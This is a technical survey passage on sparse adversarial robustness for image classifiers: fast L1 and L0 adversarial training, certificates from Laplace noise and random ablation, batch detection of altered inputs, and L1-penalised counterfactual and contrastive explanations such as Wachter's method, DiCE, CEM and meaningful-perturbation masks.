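Croce and Hein suspect that SLIDE's perturbations all have about the same sparsity, so the network is never trained on the rest of the allowed region. Raising the share from 1% to 5% prevented the collapse, but robust accuracy was only about 50% because SLIDE is a weaker attack at that setting. Tramèr and Boneh had also seen overfitting with a fixed share, so they drew the share at random and took 20 steps.

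Croce and Hein instead trained a ResNet-18 on l1-APGD, which adapts the number of features per step to each image. They used ten steps, starting with 5% of the features, and the network did not collapse. Its robust accuracy under l1-AutoAttack at ε = 12 was 60.3%, compared with 51.9% for the next best network they tested. At ε = 8, the figures were 70.6% and 60.6%. They left open why l1-APGD avoids the collapse.

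### Faster L1 training

With a ten-step attack, each weight update takes many times more computation than in ordinary training. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for a method that needs only one step in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*. They traced training instability to coordinate descent, which moves only the K features with the largest derivatives. It produces very sparse perturbations, and a network that overfits to them becomes vulnerable to denser ones within the same L1 budget.

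Their method, Fast-EG-l1, takes a step along the whole gradient and then projects onto an L1 ball:

δ ← Π(δ + α · ∇L/‖∇L‖₂).

The step has an L2 length of α = √ε, and the L1 ball used in training has a radius of 2ε, twice the testing budget. With ε = 12, the step length is about 3.5. On CIFAR-10, such a step can have an L1 norm of up to 192, far outside the radius of 24. The projection then applies soft-thresholding, so the number of changed features depends on each image's gradient rather than on a preset K.

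The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack, with training times for CIFAR-10. AutoPGD is the multi-step method, and the other three take one step.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, ε = 12 | Hours | CIFAR-100, ε = 6 | ImageNet100, ε = 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 55.8 | 2.58 | 42.2 | not reported |
| Fast-EG-l1 | 50.3 | 0.67 | 38.0 | 46.7 |
| NuAT | 48.4 | 1.01 | 36.5 | 45.8 |
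| FGSM-RS | 36.3 | 0.76 | 33.2 | 36.6 |

Fast-EG-l1 scores 5.5 points lower on CIFAR-10 but trains almost four times as fast. It slightly outperforms NuAT, the best of the earlier one-step methods. Much of its success comes from the enlarged training radius of 2ε. With a radius of ε, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 38.2%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 76.1% to 69.7%. A radius of 3ε was also worse than 2ε, with 48.1% robust accuracy and 70.1% accuracy on unaltered images.

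### Training against a limit on changed pixels

The standard methods for training classifiers to resist changes to a limited number of pixels are sAT and sTRADES, both from Zhong and Liu's work on Sparse-PGD. sAT is adversarial training with Sparse-PGD as the attack. sTRADES uses the same attack, but its loss combines the error on the original image with a penalty for predicting differently on the perturbed one. Both take 20 attack steps per training update.

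Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations*, tried to reduce the attack used in training from 20 steps to one. With 20 pixels changed on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES. Of eight existing remedies for catastrophic overfitting, five gave 0.1% or less, two gave 8.9% and 14.1%, and only NuAT, at 51.9%, came near the 20-step methods.

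One-step adversarial training against sparse changes collapses for a different reason than it does under L2 and L-infinity limits. Under those limits, the one-step attack makes changes of the wrong size, and a smaller step in the same direction may fool the network. Zhong and colleagues tested for this in a network trained with one-step sAT, which classified 77.5% of unaltered images correctly and 90.4% of images perturbed by the training attack. When they scaled the perturbations down to a fifth of their size, accuracy was still 69.1%, although sparse-AutoAttack fooled the network on every image.

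The network had zero robust accuracy because the training attack and sparse-AutoAttack picked almost entirely different pixels. Letting the training attack change more pixels increased the overlap, but with 120 pixels the network's accuracy on unaltered images fell to 32.5%, and its robust accuracy was still zero.

Zhong and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the unstable training. Let L_ε(θ) be the loss under the worst perturbation, and let δ₁ and δ₂ be the worst perturbations for weights θ₁ and θ₂. If the logits and their gradients change at limited rates, then

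‖∇L_ε(θ₁) − ∇L_ε(θ₂)‖ ≤ A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + C,

where A, B and C depend on those rates. The gradients are with respect to the weights. A tiny weight update can switch the worst perturbation to a distant one, and the bound then allows the gradient to jump. How far apart can two allowed perturbations be on CIFAR-10? The largest L2 distance is 1.0 for an L2 budget of 0.5, about 3.5 for an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and at most 4.9 for an L1 budget of 12. For 20 pixels it is about 11, because two perturbations can change entirely different pixels, for a total of 120 colour values.

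They remedy this by smoothing the loss in two ways. Soft labels set the target for the correct class below 100%, and a trade-off loss, as in sTRADES, mixes the errors on original and perturbed images. Zhong and colleagues report that this smoothing eliminates catastrophic overfitting and significantly narrows the gap between one-step and multi-step training.

### Resisting the training attack but not random search

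Even the 20-step methods partly overfit to their training attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports that when attacks could change 20 pixels, sAT and sTRADES networks classified 75% to 84% of images correctly under Sparse-PGD, but only 35% to 61% under Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients. Training on Sparse-PGD seems to have given these networks misleading gradients. Giving a new pixel the colour the gradient favours worked less well on them than giving it a random extreme colour, whereas on the nine other robust CIFAR-10 networks it worked 1.3 to 3.0 times as often as the random colour.

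A simple model in the same preprint shows why a misleading gradient hurts Sparse-PGD so much more than random search. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels help the attacker, who can change 20 pixels and needs at least ten of those to be helpful. If the gradient carries no information about which pixels are helpful, an attack that accepts every step succeeds on at most about one step in 70 million. A search that swaps pixels at random but keeps only the swaps that lower the margin builds up helpful pixels one at a time, so it succeeds after about 300 steps on average.

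The sTRADES network still resists sparse attacks far better than the L-infinity and L2 networks in the earlier comparison. But testing only with the training attack would have overestimated its robust accuracy by about 20 points, and the sAT network's by about 40.

### A certificate for L1 budgets

Unlike a failed attack, a certificate proves that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the classifier's label for a given input. Certificates therefore give a lower bound on robust accuracy.

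Two common certification methods have the network classify many randomly altered copies of the input and take the most frequent label as the output. The certificate applies to this vote, not to a single run of the network.

For an L1 budget, the random alteration is Laplace noise, drawn independently for each feature with density proportional to exp(−|z|/s), where z is the noise value and s is the noise scale. Moving the input by δ shifts the distribution of noisy copies. By the triangle inequality, the shift multiplies the density at any point by at most exp(‖δ‖₁/s), so the probability of any outcome grows by at most the same factor.

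Suppose the winning label has probability p on the original input. All other labels together have probability 1 − p, and after the perturbation they have at most (1 − p) · exp(‖δ‖₁/s). The winner keeps its majority as long as this is below ½, which gives

‖δ‖₁ < s · ln(1/(2(1 − p))).

With s = 1 and p = 0.99, the certified L1 radius is ln 50, or about 3.9. Each colour value can change by at most 1, so this radius covers any change to three of them, including any recolouring of one pixel.

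Certifying the usual budget of 12 requires heavy noise. With p = 0.99, s would need to be about 3.1, and even at s = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, more than the whole range from black to white. Using less noise would require p to be much closer to 1, and sampling limits how high a p one can establish. If all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.9993, which caps the certified radius at about 6.6s.

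### A certificate for changed pixels

Noise of this kind works well against an attacker who is limited in the total size of the changes. Random ablation, which hides most of the image, is better against an attacker who can recolour a few pixels completely. For each vote, it keeps r randomly chosen pixels and replaces the rest with a marker for "missing". If none of the kept pixels is one the attacker changed, the network receives the same input as it would from the original image and returns the same label.

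For an image with d pixels, of which the attacker changes k, the probability that a vote includes at least one changed pixel is

Δ = 1 − C(d − k, r)/C(d, r),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. The attacker can influence at most this share of the votes. If the winning label has a share p > ½ + Δ, it keeps more than half of them whatever colours the attacker chooses.

Take a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat, with 1,024 pixels, and let each vote keep 30. Suppose the network says "cat" in 9,700 of 10,000 sampled votes, so that with 99.9% confidence the true share is above 96%. If an attacker changes 20 pixels, the probability that a vote misses them all is

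(994/1024) · (993/1023) · … · (975/1005) ≈ 0.549.

Therefore Δ is about 0.451, and "cat" keeps at least 96% − 45.1% = 50.9% of the votes. With that confidence, no change to any 20 pixels can alter the result. A 90% share would certify only 17 pixels, and even a unanimous vote could certify at most 23.

Keeping fewer pixels would allow a larger certificate, but the network already has to recognise the cat from 3% of the image. Random ablation is thus a strict version of the linear classifier's defence, since the label must be recoverable from almost any small sample of pixels. Both certificates also require running the network thousands of times for each image.

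### Detecting altered inputs

A defender can also try to detect attacks rather than make the classifier robust. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of incoming images comes from the same distribution as a reference set of clean ones. It compares the features that the classifier computes just before its final layer, using two statistics. One measures how widely the features spread within each set, and the other measures how they vary when Gaussian noise perturbs the images. USAD combines the two statistics and sets the alarm threshold by repeatedly shuffling the two sets together and recomputing the combined value, which keeps the false-alarm rate at a chosen level.

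USAD detected the attack almost every time with batches of only ten images and L-infinity perturbations of 4/255, beating earlier detectors of this type by at least 24.8%. The detector had no prior information about the attacks in this comparison. Zhou and colleagues also report that USAD remains robust against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker takes the detector into account.

These main results are for L-infinity and L2 perturbations and may not carry over to sparse ones. One motivation for the noise statistic is that small perturbations leave an image just across a decision boundary, where its features are unstable. A sparse attack makes large changes to a few pixels and, if it uses its whole budget, can push the image well past the boundary. The test also gives one result for a whole batch, so an alarm doesn't identify the altered image, and a harmless shift in the incoming images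 can trigger an alarm.

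## Counterfactual explanations that change few features

People have to read counterfactual explanations and may act on them. A rejected loan applicant can follow one or two suggested changes more easily than thirty, so exact zeros in the input change matter more here than in an adversarial attack. The weights on different features also matter more.

### The original method

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, start from a trained model with score s(x) and a desired score y′. They look for the perturbation that solves

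minimise c · (s(x0 + δ) − y′)² + Σ |δᵢ|/MADᵢ.

As in EAD, c multiplies the loss. They raise it and solve again until the score is close enough to y′.

MADᵢ is the median absolute deviation of feature i, which is the median distance of people's values from the median value. For incomes of $20,000, $30,000, $50,000, $60,000 and $100,000, the median is $50,000. The distances from it are $30,000, $20,000, $0, $10,000 and $50,000, so the MAD is $20,000. If the highest earner made $1 million instead, the MAD would stay the same, while the standard deviation would grow more than tenfold. Dividing by the MAD reduces the penalty on changes to features that vary widely from person to person. The distance uses the L1 norm because it favors changing few features, which makes the explanation easier to communicate.

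### Three distances on law-school data

To show how much the choice of distance matters, Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the entrance exam, the LSAT. They asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average grade. The table shows the GPA and LSAT score in the answers for three of their five students.

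| Distance | Student 2 | Student 3 | Student 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 3.7, 48.0 | 3.3, 28.0 | 2.7, 18.3 |
| Squared differences | −1.6, 45.9 | 5.3, 28.9 | 8.4, 20.6 |
| Squared differences, each divided by the standard deviation | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.4, 33.4 | 2.9, 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, each divided by the MAD | 3.7, 32.4 | 3.3, 33.5 | 2.7, 34.9 |

Without weights, one GPA point adds as much to the distance as one exam point, although GPAs cover a much smaller range. The search therefore changed GPAs so much that it produced impossible values such as −1.6. Dividing by the standard deviation fixed this, but the search still changed both features. With the weighted L1 distance, every GPA stayed the same to at least one decimal place.

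The second distance still depends on units, because it divides a squared difference by the standard deviation rather than the variance. Grading GPAs out of 40 instead of 4 would make the GPA's part of the distance ten times larger. The weighted L1 distance wouldn't change, because the difference and the MAD would both grow tenfold.

The network takes race as a number, 0 for white and 1 for black, and the first searches returned meaningless values such as 0.3 and −0.4. Wachter and colleagues then ran each search twice, with race fixed at 0 and at 1, and kept the result closer to the original input. Under all three distances, this changed the race of both black students to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged isn't evidence that race was irrelevant, because it shows only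 some of what the decision depends on.

An example with only three features is a weak test of sparsity. In another example, a network scored diabetes risk from eight features, and the search used the weighted L1 distance. Of the three explanations shown in the paper, two changed only the serum insulin level and one changed both insulin and plasma glucose.

### A separate threshold for each feature

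In the proximal gradient method, the weights replace the single threshold ηλ with ηλ/MADᵢ for feature i. The stationarity conditions change in the same way, so an unchanged feature must satisfy

|gᵢ| ≤ λ/MADᵢ, or equivalently MADᵢ · |gᵢ| ≤ λ.

The product MADᵢ · gᵢ is the slope of the loss per MAD of movement, so weighting the penalty is the same as measuring every feature in MADs and using the unweighted L1 norm.

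Suppose an applicant's score must rise by 0.5, and the score increases by 0.00002 per dollar of income and 0.05 per year in the current job. Changing one feature alone would take either $25,000 more income or 10 more years in the job. Minimizing the L1 norm favors the 10 years, because 10 is a smaller number than 25,000.

| Units | Income change | Job change | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars, years | 25,000 | 10 | Job |
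| Tens of thousands of dollars, years | 2.5 | 10 | Income |
| MADs of $40,000 and 8 years | 0.625 | 1.25 | Income |
| MADs of $15,000 and 8 years | 1.67 | 1.25 | Job |

The model and the applicant are the same in every row, so the unit of measurement alone determines the explanation. Using the MAD removes the arbitrary choice between dollars and tens of thousands of dollars, but the MAD depends on the group of people used to compute it. If the MAD of time in the job is 8 years, the explanation changes once the MAD of income falls below $20,000.

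Measuring changes in MADs also makes the search practical. For the loss ½(0.5 − gain)², the largest step size that satisfies η ≤ 1/L in raw units is about 400, and the first gradient step raises income by less than half a cent. In MADs of $40,000 and 8 years, the score's slopes are 0.8 and 0.4, so the step size can be 1.25 and the first gradient step raises income by half a MAD, or $20,000.

A wide spread of incomes doesn't mean that any one person can easily earn more. Salazar, Denton and Salleb-Aouissi (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models*, assess counterfactuals by how far each feature moves through the population's percentiles, which doesn't depend on units. One of their costs sums

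|log((1 − Q′)/(1 − Q))| + |log(Q′/Q)|

over the features, where Q and Q′ are the percentiles before and after the change, as fractions. Moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile costs 0.20, while moving from the 90th to the 95th costs 0.75. This reflects their view that change is harder at the extremes.

The MAD is zero when more than half of the people share the same value, which makes the weight infinite. This happens with every yes-or-no feature unless the two answers are equally common. *DECE* (2020), a tool for exploring a model's decisions, uses weights of 1/(1 + MAD), which are always finite. But the added 1 makes the result depend on units again, unless someone rescales the features first. In the example with MADs of $40,000 and 8 years, these weights give penalties of 0.625 for changing income and 1.11 for changing time in the job. Measuring time in the job in decades lowers the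 second penalty to 0.56, so the explanation changes time in the job instead of income.

### Getting exact zeros

Wachter and colleagues used Adam and considered the choice of optimiser relatively unimportant. It matters for sparsity, because Adam seldom produces exact zeros, while proximal steps with thresholds ηλ/MADᵢ would. They also started each run from random values, so every feature began the search already changed. (The different starting points had a purpose, since they led to different local minima that can serve as alternative explanations.)

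Another approach is to restore features to their original values after the search. DiCE, introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019), does this and looks for several counterfactuals at once. Its objective combines a hinge loss, the MAD-weighted L1 distance and a reward for diversity. For two counterfactuals, the reward is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², where D is the distance between them, so it is 0 if they are identical. For the income-only and job-only changes in the loan example, D is 0.94, because DiCE averages over features, and the reward is 0.73. Showing an applicant both options makes the explanation less dependent on the choice of units.

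Mothilal and colleagues leave the number of changed features out of the objective because it isn't convex, and reduce it afterwards. The greedy version of this step restores features to their original values one at a time, as long as the model still gives the desired output. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) describes this version as optional.

Greedy restoration can fail to find the sparsest explanation even with two features. Suppose the search returns $15,000 more income and 5 more years in the job, which raise the score by 0.30 and 0.25 respectively. Restoring either feature leaves the score short of the required 0.5, so both changes stay, although $25,000 more income would have been enough on its own. Restoration misses this solution because it can only undo changes, not increase them.

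*DECE* allows for this by keeping the k features with the largest weighted changes, then repeating the search with the gradients of all the others masked. With k = 1, it would find a valid single change in the example. But it would keep the job, whose weighted change is 0.56, over income, at 0.37, and would then have to extend the job to 10 years. That is a weighted change of 1.11, while changing only income would take 0.625. The feature that changes most in the first search isn't always the one that needs the smallest change on its own.

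For linear models, mixed-integer programming can find the best answer exactly. Such a program minimises a linear or quadratic cost under linear constraints and can require some variables to be whole numbers. Mothilal and colleagues credit Russell, a co-author of the 2017 paper, with an efficient method of this kind for finding diverse counterfactuals. Salazar and colleagues formulate one for linear support vector machines, which classify by the sign of a score wᵀx + b. To make the absolute values linear, they add a variable dᵢ for each feature and minimise Σdᵢ subject to

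Wᵢδᵢ ≤ dᵢ and −Wᵢδᵢ ≤ dᵢ,

where Wᵢ is the feature's weight in the distance. At the solution, dᵢ equals Wᵢ|δᵢ|. They also require a score of at least 1 on the desired side. This keeps the counterfactual at least 1/‖w‖₂ from the boundary, so a small shortfall in carrying out the advice doesn't reverse the decision.

This program minimises the total weighted change, which can involve more features than necessary. To change at most k features, one can add a variable zᵢ that is 0 or 1 for each feature and require |δᵢ| ≤ Uᵢzᵢ and Σzᵢ ≤ k, where Uᵢ is the largest possible change in feature i. Suppose the applicant's income can rise by at most $20,000. The smallest weighted L1 change is then $20,000 more income and 2 more years in the job, with a total weighted change of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. With k = 1, the program returns 10 more years in the job, with a weighted change of 1.25.

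Tree ensembles, often the most accurate models for tabular data, have no useful gradients. *NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2022) handles them by finding the most similar person in the training data whom the model correctly puts in a different class. It copies that person's values into the original input one at a time until the label changes, and leaves all other features exactly as they were. It always finds an answer, because copying every value reproduces the other person. But it tries only that person's values, so it can change a feature more than necessary. If that person earns $60,000 more than the applicant, an explanation that changes income will raise it by $60,000, even if $25,000 would be enough.

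### Putting the count in the loss

Gradient descent can't directly minimize the number of changed features, because the gradient of that count is zero almost everywhere. For example, reducing a $5,000 rise in income to $4,999 doesn't alter the count. The gradient therefore gives no information about which features to restore to their original values.

*GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2025) includes a term for the share of features that change by at least a chosen amount ε. The other terms cover the model's output, the MAD-weighted L1 distance, closeness to real data and diversity, and Adam minimises the sum. The table gives the share of features changed.

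| Version | Credit approval | Fetal health |
|---|---|---|
| Model output and distance only | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| The same two terms plus the count | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| All terms except the count | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| All terms | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| All terms, without restarts | 0.27 | 0.51 |

Adding the count to the first two terms made no difference on a third dataset, about obesity, but had a large effect on the fetal health data. Although the count can't guide Adam within a run, it probably helps to select results. When a run ends with too high a total loss, Sanderson and colleagues add random noise to the changed features and run Adam again. They then return the result with the lowest total loss. That total includes the count, so the count can affect which result they keep.

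The last row supports this explanation. Without restarts, the count is still in the loss, but the share of changed features is about the same as when the count is removed. The evidence isn't conclusive, because removing an extra 10% penalty on terms above their target levels had almost as large an effect (0.24 and 0.49), and the table has no error bars. A smooth count, such as the one in σ-zero, would give Adam a gradient to follow.

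The method of Wachter and colleagues doesn't use a count of changed features, but on the credit data it changed a smaller share of features (0.10) than GradCFA (0.18) or DiCE (0.28). However, the model gave its counterfactuals an average probability of only 0.56 for the desired class, compared with 0.78 for GradCFA's, and a higher probability generally requires more change. *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that a method can also appear sparser because it fails on difficult inputs, which need larger changes and are left out of its average.

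### Categories, fixed features and causal links

A counterfactual that changes few features can still be infeasible. One of GradCFA's published counterfactuals lowers a credit applicant's age from 34 to 28.5, and another reduces a person's height from 1.75 to 1.68 metres. The method lets users hold a feature fixed or allow it only to increase, but they have to set these rules themselves.

A proximal method can follow such rules exactly. Salazar and colleagues suggest an infinite weight for features that nobody can change, such as family history. This makes the threshold infinite, so the change to those features stays at zero. For a feature that can only increase, the box constraint sets the lower limit of the change to zero, and clipping after thresholding enforces that limit.

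Categories need different treatment because most models give each option its own entry, which is 1 for the person's category and 0 for the others. Switching from "tenant" to "owner" changes two entries, so the L1 norm and the L0 count are both 2, even though a person would call this one change. DiCE instead counts any change of category as a distance of 1. A gradient search can also stop at a mixture, such as 0.6 tenant and 0.4 owner. GradCFA penalises the squared difference between the sum of the entries and 1, but this penalty is also zero for that mixture. A mixed-integer program can exclude mixtures by requiring every entry to be 0 or 1 and the entries to sum to 1.

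Features can also affect one another. An applicant who stays in a job for ten more years will be ten years older and probably better paid. In *FCx*, Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026) train a network to generate counterfactuals that follow two kinds of rules. Experts supply the hard rules, for example that age can't fall and that anyone who gains a higher level of education must also get older. An algorithm infers the soft rules from the data by testing which features are statistically independent of each other. Markou and colleagues say their method guarantees feasibility, but their objective adds the rules as penalties, which discourage violations without ruling them out.

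Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2026), in *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*, represent the links between features as a graph, which an expert can draw or an algorithm can learn from data. The graph contains linear relations, which stop the search from changing one linked feature alone, and conditional probabilities, which mark combinations such as a pregnant man as impossible. The search uses no gradients. They tested the method on 140 datasets and at an email-marketing company. They use the graph to check plausibility and don't claim it is a universally valid causal model.

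Sparsity is harder to define when one action changes several features. Suppose each extra year in the job also raises income by $3,000. A year then adds 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11 to the applicant's score, so about 4.5 years are enough, and income rises by about $13,600. Dividing each change by its feature's MAD (8 years for time in the job, $40,000 for income) gives a total of 0.57 + 0.34 = 0.91, which is more than the 0.625 for raising income directly. But the applicant takes only one action, staying in the job, and that change alone contributes 0.57. The preferred explanation therefore depends on whether the penalty applies to every changed feature, which favours raising income directly, or only to actions, which favours staying in the job.

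Wachter and colleagues treat features as independent, partly because people can use counterfactuals to check their records for mistakes, and a mistake in the recorded income doesn't alter the recorded time in the job. Suppose errors are independent and each feature's error follows a Laplace distribution whose scale is that feature's MAD. The probability density of a set of errors δ is then proportional to exp(−Σ|δᵢ|/MADᵢ), so the closest counterfactual is the most likely set of errors that would have changed the decision. This reasoning doesn't apply to someone who wants advice on what to do next.

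### Counterfactual images

All the features of an image have the same units, so the choice of weights matters less, but the L1 norm causes a different problem. Boreiko and colleagues search within a fixed distance of the original image for the one that the classifier gives the highest probability of belonging to a chosen class. With an ordinary network, this search produces an adversarial example, in which the probability rises but nothing typical of the class appears. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) had already concluded in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* that visual counterfactuals require a robust model. Boreiko and colleagues used an ImageNet network trained against L2 attacks and then fine-tuned against attacks in several norms.

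Changes made under an L2 budget spread across the image, including the background, while those made under an L1 budget were extremely sparse and gave single pixels unnatural colours. The L1 budget was 400. With that budget, the steepest step that keeps values within their allowed range would push about 800 of an image's roughly 150,000 values to the ends of that range, if each had half a unit of room on average.

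Boreiko and colleagues chose p = 1.5 as a compromise. Under the dual-norm rule given earlier, a value whose derivative is a tenth of the largest then moves a hundredth as far as the value with the largest derivative, compared with a tenth as far at p = 2. This concentrates the change on influential pixels without forcing them to extremes, but few values stay exactly unchanged.

They compared the three norms by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones. Lower values are better. They also asked 18 machine-learning researchers to judge counterfactuals for 94 target images.

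| | p = 1 | p = 1.5 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 400 | 50 | 12 |
| Average FID, fine-tuned network | 22.6 | 14.8 | 15.5 |
| Average FID, before fine-tuning | 27.6 | 16.4 | 15.6 |
| Judged realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| Judged to add meaningful features of the class | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Judged subtle but understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

The evidence against p = 1 is consistent, but the advantage of p = 1.5 over p = 2 is modest. Before fine-tuning, p = 2 had a slightly better FID. In the user study, p = 1.5 did significantly better on realism (p-value 0.02) and subtlety, but not on meaningfulness. The p-values are probably too low, because the significance test assumes independent ratings and the same few people rated many images. The comparisons also used only one budget per norm, and a different budget could change the ranking. Duhme and colleagues favoured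 values of p from 1.3 to 1.5, but for attacks rather than explanations.

Boreiko and colleagues also used the counterfactuals to find faults in classifiers. Counterfactuals for the class "Granny Smith", a green apple, repeatedly contained marks that looked like text. The researchers found watermarks on 90 of the class's 1,300 training images, 53 of them from the same stock-photo agency. They then added that agency's watermark to the test images and measured precision, the share of images labelled Granny Smith that were in that class. Precision fell from 61.1% to 43.8% for the fine-tuned network and from 90.3% to 53.2% for a standard ResNet-50, which had not been used to generate the counterfactuals.

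## Explanations that select a small set of features

A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected applicant what would have to change. An explanation can also name the features of the existing input that led to the decision, but "led to" has several meanings. Suppose a model labels a picture "cat" if it shows pointed ears or whiskers, unless it also shows a mane, which makes it "lion". A photograph shows ears and whiskers but no mane. One could ask:

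- Which of the features present are enough for the label? Ears alone are enough, and so are whiskers alone.
- Which absent features would change the label? A mane would.
- Which features would have to go to destroy the label? Ears and whiskers would both have to go.

If the model required both ears and whiskers, neither would be enough alone, but deleting either would make the model drop the label. A small set of features that correctly answers one question can therefore be a wrong answer to another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the terms "sufficiency" for tests that keep only the top-ranked features and "comprehensiveness" for tests that remove them. An L1 penalty can help answer all three questions, depending on whether it applies to what the search keeps, adds or deletes.

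### Pertinent positives and pertinent negatives

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presents the contrastive explanations method (CEM), which searches for pertinent positives and pertinent negatives, two terms borrowed from medicine. Cough, cold and fever could mean flu or pneumonia, but the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. The cough, cold and fever are pertinent positives, and the missing sputum and chills are pertinent negatives.

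A pertinent negative is a small addition δ that changes the predicted class. CEM solves

minimise c · f_neg(x0 + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x0 + δ − AE(x0 + δ)‖₂²,

where δ can add signal but not remove any. The loss f_neg is the margin of the original class, cut off at −κ, as in an untargeted attack. The next two terms are the elastic net from the EAD attack.

A pertinent positive is a small part r of the input that gets the original class by itself:

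minimise c · f_pos(r) + β‖r‖₁ + ‖r‖₂² + γ‖r − AE(r)‖₂²,

where r can remove signal but not add any. The loss f_pos is EAD's targeted loss, with the original class as the target. The L1 norm here measures what remains, so a sparse r usually means a large change to the input. The search can also keep a pixel at only part of its original brightness.

AE is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on digits reconstructs digits well and unfamiliar patterns badly, so the last term penalises images that don't look like digits. If no good autoencoder is available, the term can be removed by setting γ to zero.

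CEM solves both problems much as EAD does, with FISTA and a round-by-round search for c, but it also clips after each momentum step. Like EAD, it doesn't scale the threshold by the step size, so with β = 0.1 and an initial step size of 0.01, the effective L1 weight starts at 10. Without the autoencoder term, a pixel can leave zero on the first iteration only if c times the slope of the loss exceeds 10. Since c starts at 0.1, the slope must exceed 100, so CEM may well return nothing until c has grown.

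### Digits and invoices

On MNIST, Dhurandhar and colleagues explained a network with 99.4% test accuracy. For one image of a 3, the pertinent positive looked like a thin 3, and the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top that would have turned the 3 into a 5. With the autoencoder, the pertinent positives contained all the pixels found without it and more, which made the explanations less sparse but easier to read. For a 2, the search without the autoencoder kept only a small piece of the tail, which was enough for the network to classify it as a 2 but hard for a person to recognise.

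The tabular experiment used a company's invoices, which a three-layer network classified as low, medium or high risk with 91.6% accuracy. One low-risk invoice involved unusually high spending and a vendor that was registered with the company and had a business identification number. CEM selected the registration and the identification number as pertinent positives, and the vendor being from a high-risk country as the pertinent negative. The expert agreed that a vendor from such a country would have raised the risk.

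Experts judged explanations for 45 invoices, 15 from each class. They accepted 90.3% of CEM's pertinent positives, compared with 88.2% and 86.6% of the positively relevant features from two older methods, LRP and LIME. The difference between CEM and LRP is about one invoice. The experts also accepted 94.7% of CEM's pertinent negatives, for which the older methods had no equivalent. Expert acceptance shows that an explanation is plausible, but a model can reach its decision in a way that no expert would expect.

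The method's pertinent positives always kept the original class, and its pertinent negatives always changed it. This result doesn't independently validate the explanations, because the search accepts only results that meet those conditions.

### Does zero mean absent?

CEM assumes that a feature with a value of zero is missing. Dhurandhar and colleagues say this holds for MNIST because the black background has the value zero, but their supplement gives a pixel range of −0.5 to 0.5, on which zero is mid-grey. If the network received images on that scale, the "missing" pixels in a pertinent positive were grey, and the stated limits on r prevented it from keeping any black pixels.

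The reference value used for missing pixels can reverse an explanation. Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a label applies when x₁ − 2x₂ is above 0.4. In an image, pixel 1 is white and pixel 2 is black. If missing pixels are set to black, keeping only pixel 1 gives a score of 1, so the white pixel is sufficient for the label. If they are set to mid-grey (0.5), keeping only pixel 1 gives 1 − 1 = 0, which is too low, but keeping only pixel 2 gives 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the black pixel is sufficient instead.

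For invoices, zero is a reasonable reference when a feature records whether something happened. It makes less sense for age or income, where zero is an extreme value. For colour photographs, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the most common pixel value as no signal, but in a picture of a blue bird against a blue sky, this would treat much of the bird as absent.

CEM can only add to the input when searching for a pertinent negative, which also restricts the pertinent negatives it can find. For example, it can't report that erasing part of an 8 can make it a 3.

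### Learning a mask

CEM's penalty depends on pixel values, so a bright pixel adds more to it than a dim one. A mask removes this dependence by giving every pixel a number m between 0 (deleted) and 1 (kept). Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for the smallest deletion that makes a class score collapse:

minimise f_c(masked image) + λ Σ(1 − mᵤ), with 0 ≤ mᵤ ≤ 1 at every pixel u.

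Here f_c is the network's probability for class c. The paper also describes the opposite search, which keeps as little of the image as possible while preserving the score. Deleting a pixel can mean replacing it with a constant, adding noise or blurring it, and the paper mostly uses blur.

With a constant replacement value μ, the change to a pixel is (1 − m)(μ − x0). An ordinary L1 penalty on the input change would be zero for deleting a pixel that already equals μ and largest for deleting the pixels furthest from μ. The mask penalty weights every pixel equally, so it measures the deleted area.

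The mask penalty also makes exact zeros easier to get. Since 1 − m can't be negative, the penalty is linear over the allowed range, with its only corner at the boundary, where 1 − m = 0. So taking an ordinary gradient step on the whole objective and then clipping gives the same result as soft-thresholding and clipping. Even Adam, which tends to overshoot zero, can leave 1 − m at exactly zero for a pixel if the program clips the mask after each step.

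Without further restrictions, the search found masks that exploited flaws in the network. For one photograph, the mask drew sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky instead of deleting the pole that was there. The final objective therefore has several safeguards:

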